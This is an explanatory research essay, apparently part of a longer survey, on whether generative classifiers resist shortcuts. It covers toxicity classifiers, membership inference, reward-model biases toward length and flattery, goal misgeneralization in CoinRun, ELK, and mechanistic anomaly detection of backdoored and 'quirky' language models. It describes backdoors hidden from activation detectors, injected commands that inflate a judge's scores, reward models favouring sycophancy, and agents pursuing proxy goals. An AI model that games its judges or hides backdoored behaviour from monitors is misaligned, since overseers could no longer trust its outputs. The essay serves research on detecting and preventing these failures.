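The two studies may also have used different decision thresholds. Bayes' rule multiplies p(x|y) by p(y), and if 88.6% of comments are not toxic, p(y) favours "not toxic" by

log(0.886 / 0.114) = 2.05 nats

Li and colleagues' text classifier scores each label by summing only the log-probabilities of the words that follow the label symbol. As described, this score leaves out the label prior p(y), so it treats the two labels as equally common. This should make the classifier answer "toxic" more often, which would help explain why its overall accuracy of 79.8% was lower than it would get by always answering "not toxic".

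Kasa and colleagues also say they assume the labels are equally common, but the sum in their scoring formula includes the label's own probability. If their code followed the formula, their generative classifier was less likely to answer "toxic" than the one Li and colleagues built. Both results could then be correct, and neither would be strong evidence about shortcuts.

Researchers could test this without retraining by adding a constant to each model's score for "toxic" and adjusting it until every model from both studies labels the same share of comments toxic. Any remaining difference in worst-group accuracy would be much better evidence that the models differ in shortcut use. Comparing how often each model wrongly flags harmless comments that mention a demographic group would be better still. The threshold may matter little, since the scores for the two labels could easily differ by far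 more than 2 nats on a long comment.

A threshold alone can't explain why BERT beat the generative GPT-2 in the table, because BERT was better both overall and on the worst group, by 1.9 and 5.5 points respectively at the large size. The generative model may simply have been worse at recognising toxicity, just as the generative classifier on Waterbirds may have been better at recognising birds. The language experiments also used one random seed, so a gap of a few points could be partly chance.

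### Moving the label to the end

The studies' results conflict most directly on the position of the label. When Li and colleagues moved the label from the start of each comment to the end, worst-group accuracy fell by 26 points. For Kasa and colleagues' large GPT-2, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 54.0%, the highest figure in their table.

Rare labels could also account for part of this conflict. A model that predicts the label after the comment learns how common each label is, because that is part of p(y|x). In the first study, moving the label may therefore have made the classifier less likely to predict "toxic", as well as changing what it learned. In the second, if p(y) was already part of the score, moving the label would have changed only what the model learned.

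Kasa and colleagues suggest that pseudo-generative models do better because they classify in a single pass, without scoring the full text under each label. The number of passes can't be the reason, however. With the label at the end, the score for a comment and a label is

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

and the first term is the same for every label. Scoring the full text once per label would give exactly the same answers as a single pass. The difference must come from learning p(y|x) directly instead of deriving it from p(x|y), and in that respect the pseudo-generative model is discriminative.

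The benefit was also uneven. Among the pretrained models, the pseudo-generative GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT, and among the small models it almost failed. The results for the medium and large models still suggest that learning to predict text can help a classifier that decides by p(y|x), contrary to what Li and colleagues found in their test.

### Leakage of training data

Modelling the input has a privacy cost as well. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a classifier's outputs to work out whether a particular text was in its training data. Makroo and colleagues proved that the best attacker's advantage can't exceed the sum of two parts:

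TV(P(x), Q(x)) + E[TV(P(y|x), Q(y|x))]

P is the distribution learned by the model under attack, and Q is the one learned by a similar model trained on other data. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A generative classifier can leak through both parts, while a discriminative one can leak only through the second.

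In tests on nine text datasets, the strongest attack used a separate model trained to recognise training examples from the classifier's label probabilities and the true label. Its average AUROC was 0.81 for autoregressive generative classifiers, 0.76 for text diffusion models, 0.62 for discriminative classifiers and 0.56 for masked language models. The generative classifiers' label probabilities revealed more about the training data even though converting scores to label probabilities cancels p(x). Attacks on the raw scores, which still contain p(x), worked better on every kind of model.

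Kasa and colleagues cite this leakage as a reason to doubt that generative classifiers resist shortcuts, since it suggests that modelling the text increases memorisation. This is weak evidence, because a model can memorise many comments and still use the right features to choose between labels, and none of the leakage tests measured worst-group accuracy.

Putting the label at the end reduced the leak but did not remove the memorisation behind it. In the large models, the strongest attack scored 0.77 against the ordinary generative classifier. It scored 0.55 against the pseudo-generative one when that model gave only label probabilities from a single pass, but 0.95 when the same model scored the full text with each label in turn. Makroo and colleagues therefore recommend the single-pass version for sensitive data, and advise developers to release probabilities instead of raw scores.

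## Reward models and anomaly detectors that may learn a proxy

In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, classifiers often judge the behaviour of other models. A developer who trains a language model on a judge's scores needs the judge to follow the intended target, such as whether an answer is correct. If a proxy such as length correlated with that target in the judge's training data, the judge may have learned the proxy instead. An agent that learns a goal from rewards can make the same mistake. Learning a proxy can do more harm in a judge than in a classifier of bird photographs, because training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, including responses that satisfy the proxy but miss the target.

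### Length and flattery

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x, so y stands here for a response instead of a class label. Developers usually train the model on pairs of responses that people have compared, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Any feature that separates preferred from rejected responses lowers this loss, whether or not it was the reason for the preference.

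*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses to add one suspect feature at a time, then compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered version. Across four reward models, the mismatch with people's preferences exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon and was substantial for length and flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts that contained a user's mistake, scoring 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For a significant portion of the prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average.

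Such biases are hard to remove because they overlap with quality, as when people do want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. The paper also argues that correcting one bias redirects training towards others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested. It argues that some biases are hard to remove with simple corrections because they lie along the same direction in the network's activations as the reward itself.

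### An agent that learned to run right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard example of a learned goal that fails this way. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

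The raw score can hide the failure because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

A few training examples in which the proxy fails can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The language-model agents in *Spurious Tool Use* needed many more exceptions. They learned to search the web in response to an irrelevant tag when the tag matched the question type in at least 80% of training examples, and mostly did not when it matched in 70% or fewer.

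### Three meanings of "generative"

Researchers have proposed several kinds of "generative" reward model, but only one closely resembles analysis by synthesis:

- A backward scorer measures how probable the prompt is given the response. If the prompt is the input and the candidate responses are the labels, this is p(x|y).
- A verdict-writing model reads the prompt and the response and writes a judgement in words. The judgement is the label, so the model still estimates the probability of a label given its input, as a discriminative classifier does.
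- A reward model with an added text loss produces an ordinary score but also learns to predict text during training. It is a close relative of the pseudo-generative classifier.

### Inferring the prompt from the response

Bayes' rule shows which shortcuts a backward scorer should resist:

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y) + log p(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the score depends on how much more probable the response becomes once the prompt is known. A stock compliment is about equally probable after any prompt, so it has little effect on the score. Agreeing with a particular mistake in the prompt raises the score because it makes the prompt easier to infer. Restating the question would raise it even more.

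In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict text from right to left, which lets it compute p(x|y) directly. They combined this score with the usual forward likelihood to choose among candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by up to 6.6% on AIME 2024 problems and up to 15% on AMC 2023 problems.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler method called FLIP. A language model reads only the response and writes the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The reward is the word overlap between this guess and the real instruction. Wang and colleagues tested 13 small models on RewardBench2, where a judge picks the best of four responses and random choice scores 25%. The table compares FLIP with the best of three methods that ask the same models to judge responses directly.

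| Type of task | Best direct judgement | FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% |

The paper reports that FLIP improved on small judges by an average of 79.6%, but those judges did worse than guessing on average. FLIP clearly beat chance only at recognising off-topic responses. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can reveal the problem just as clearly as a correct one, so a good fit between response and prompt is only a proxy for quality. Even on the topic test, FLIP's advantage nearly disappeared with a strong model. GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% with FLIP and 73.4% as a direct judge.

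Wang and colleagues also tried to raise the scores of rejected responses by inserting either a command to choose the response or a paraphrase of the instruction. FLIP remained the most accurate method. They acknowledge that copying the instruction into the response is still a possible attack, and that FLIP would need to reverse its scores for prompts that should be refused.

None of these experiments tests shortcut learning in the way the Waterbirds comparison did. FLIP does not train on preference labels, so it cannot learn a shortcut from them. No published experiment appears to have trained a backward scorer and a discriminative reward model on the same preferences, then tested both after a known proxy stopped working.

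### Reading the reward from a likelihood ratio

The nearest controlled comparison concerns a different use of likelihoods. An implicit reward model scores a response by

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the language model after training, π_ref is the same model before training, and β is a constant. An explicit reward model instead adds one output layer to the language model and reads the score from that. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from six language models, with the same preference data and the same loss.

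The implicit models tended to do worse on ordinary test data and on paraphrased or translated responses. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models' reliance on individual words. Raising the implicit reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or lower it, because the paraphrase contains different words.

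An experiment also ruled out the explanation that implicit reward models struggle because they have to learn to generate good responses. The task was to recognise closed routes that visit every point of a network once. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate and the explicit one 98.0%, even though the implicit model could not generate any correct routes.

These results count against the idea that scoring the whole response by likelihood automatically reduces reliance on surface cues. They are weaker evidence about generative training, because the models were trained with the discriminative loss given earlier. The distinction between the two kinds of training is not entirely sharp, however. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) proves that, under a standard model of how people choose, fitting a reward model to their comparisons amounts to estimating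 a probability distribution over responses. The paper warns that a model trained only on long texts could give short ones a higher likelihood while almost never generating them, much as image models gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than the images they were trained on.

### Judges that write out a verdict

Verdict-writing models have more favourable results under distribution shift. In *GRAM* (2025), a discriminative reward model did better than a verdict-writing one on 1,000 test examples like its training data, but worse on 3,000 examples from RewardBench, a different benchmark. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares generative and discriminative critics, which predict how much reward an unfinished solution will earn. The generative critic had a modestly lower squared error on familiar mathematics problems. Its advantage grew with the shift, and on the harder AIME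 2024 problems its error was more than 50% lower.

The "generative" label probably explains little of this. Writing lets a model reason before it answers and use more of what it already learned as a language model. Razin and colleagues tested a version that answers only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response is good, and it behaved much like an explicit reward model.

Ranking responses better also may not make a reward model more useful for training. *RRC* (2026) trained both kinds of reward model from the same three-billion-parameter model on the same preferences. The verdict-writing model ranked responses significantly better, but most of this advantage disappeared when its scores were used as rewards. The paper attributes the loss to the model's training, which taught it to compare responses rather than score each one.

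A model can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) calls this spurious correctness and measures it by having another model check the written explanations. For one 32-billion-parameter judge, the rate was 36.7% on RewardBench2 and 62.4% on a second benchmark. A smaller general-purpose model had rates of 20.1% and 36.9%. These figures are only indirect evidence of shortcuts, because a model's written explanation may not describe what caused its verdict.

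### Adding a text loss

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) keeps the language model's text output and trains it alongside the reward score, so that learning the score does not distort the features they share. The paper's two main text losses are ordinary text prediction and DPO. DPO applies the discriminative loss to the likelihood ratio that Razin and colleagues studied, so it does not teach the model to describe text in general.

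*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminative reward model with backward inference. A decoder was trained to recover a numerical summary of the prompt's intent from the response, and the decoder's error was used to regularise the reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. On its own, the decoder picked the shorter and less sycophantic candidate 87.7% of the time, as the cancellation argument would predict for stock flattery. These results are encouraging, but RewardBench mixes many kinds of prompt and does not isolate cases where a proxy fails.

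The added loss here concerns the link between prompt and response. That may matter because the evidence for simply learning to predict the text is mixed. Doing so made no difference in Li and colleagues' test on toxic comments, but it helped some models in Kasa and colleagues' test.

### What the labels leave open

If two concepts both fit every label, better modelling cannot determine which one a person meant. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a sequence of actions. It may correctly predict that they will show a diamond because it also predicts that a thief will leave a fake. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond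 is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. Two very different reporters would pass that training:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

A model that reports the truth and a human simulator, which predicts what people would say, give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so their training loss is identical in those cases. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator has the lower loss.

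A complete model of the data would have to cover both the diamond and people's beliefs about it, just as a complete model of Waterbirds covers both bird and background. So modelling everything does not determine which of the two a classifier relies on. The preference for consistent features that helped in the Gaussian experiments could even favour people's beliefs over the diamond. When people make mistakes, a simulation of their judgement matches the labels more consistently than the truth does, so the LDA formula would give it more weight.

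Training data sometimes doesn't determine which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, with rewards that did not indicate whether colour or shape mattered. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. When the red line did not block the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

Preference labels have the same gap, since they record which response was preferred but not why. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built a reward model from a list of named behaviours and fitted it to preferences that a language model had given under written principles. The principles discouraged sycophancy, yet the fitted model rewarded it. The paper corrected this by requiring undesirable behaviours to have zero or negative weights. The labels alone would not have supplied this constraint, which relied on people deciding which behaviours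 were undesirable.

### Whether a richer model helps

Christiano and colleagues also give the main reply to this worry. The predictor has to model the vault to predict the video, so the most natural way for a reporter to answer questions may be to translate what the predictor has learned. More generally, a model that has learned about the whole input at least contains the intended concept, and a few well-chosen labels might be enough to pick it out.

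Results from CoinRun support the first part of this reply. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the decision to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. No method could recover the intended goal by reading an agent that doesn't represent the coin, whereas a model that had to predict the whole screen would probably need to represent it.

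A classifier can still rely on a shortcut when its features include the intended concept. The two-stage VAE of Yang and colleagues encoded both the colour and the shape of each digit, but the classifier fitted to its codes still used colour. The linear classifier on DINOv2 features did well on Waterbirds, whose training set included exceptions showing that the background was not the target. The rich features and the informative labels probably both mattered.

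The intended concept is also not always the simplest one to extract. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only coarse counts and think in terms of moving objects. A direct translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object. A human simulator needs only the rules people use for objects, which grow more slowly as the patterns get larger. For large enough patterns, a preference for simple reporters would therefore select the human simulator.

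Data from the new setting can help even without labels. In the *CoinRun* follow-up, an agent continued to learn, without rewards, on levels with the coin in other places. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. This approach requires access to cases where the proxy and the goal differ, which developers may not have before deployment.

### Looking for abnormal reasons

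ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that doesn't require choosing the right concept in advance. Researchers would start with trusted cases in which a camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and find an explanation of how the predictor's internal calculations produce that image. They would then check whether the same explanation applies to a new input. If a thief has substituted a fake, the picture may be identical, but the predictor's calculations should produce it in a different way.

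Mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that a network processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary detection of unfamiliar inputs flags inputs that are themselves unusual. A network can process a strange photograph normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally. ARC does not yet have a satisfactory definition of "explanation", so experiments have used simpler substitutes, often a statistical model of the network's activations on trusted inputs.

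Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors were trained on easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to flag Bob-like behaviour on harder questions with new names. The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets.

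| What the detector measured | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, distance from the trusted average | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, isolation from trusted examples | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effect of each attention head on the answer, isolation | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Normalizing flow, density | not given | 0.581 |
| Normalizing flow, distance from the trusted average | not given | 0.737 |

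The averages hide large differences between tasks. For Llama, detectors averaged 0.932 on addition but 0.528 on judging sentiment and 0.494 on questions about city populations. For Mistral, they averaged 0.909 on the population questions. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but not yet when missing an anomaly would be serious.

The flow's results follow the same pattern as the image experiments. On addition, its density scored 0.475, while distance from the trusted average, measured in the same flow's output, scored 0.994. Because the flow had learned from the original language model, its density measures how typical an activation is for that model in general. The task requires comparing the activation with the trusted examples, which the distance does.

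Detectors on activations also worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when their answers would differ. The detectors may have recognised a different way of reaching the answer, which is what the method is meant to detect. They may equally have recognised the kind of name, since adding more names to the original datasets made detection harder on most of them.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used a different approach because an attacker can design inputs that cause harmful behaviour while keeping the activations normal. Their detector makes many small random changes to the network's weights. After each change, it records the loss on the new input, treating the network's own answer as correct, and the loss on each trusted example. If the network processes the new input in the same way as the trusted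 examples, their losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation suggests that the input is anomalous.

They tested it mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a trigger. On image networks, it scored 0.93 on a standard measure of defence effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 across several kinds of backdoor, even when the models had been trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors. The detector does not model the distribution of inputs or activations, so its success is not evidence for generative modelling.

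A backdoor is also easier to detect than most learned proxies. It stays inactive on trusted inputs, so its activation departs from normal processing. A reward model that has always favoured length uses the same mechanism on trusted examples as on a long, wrong answer. Unless the trusted examples exclude that mechanism, this kind of detector would have no basis for flagging the answer.
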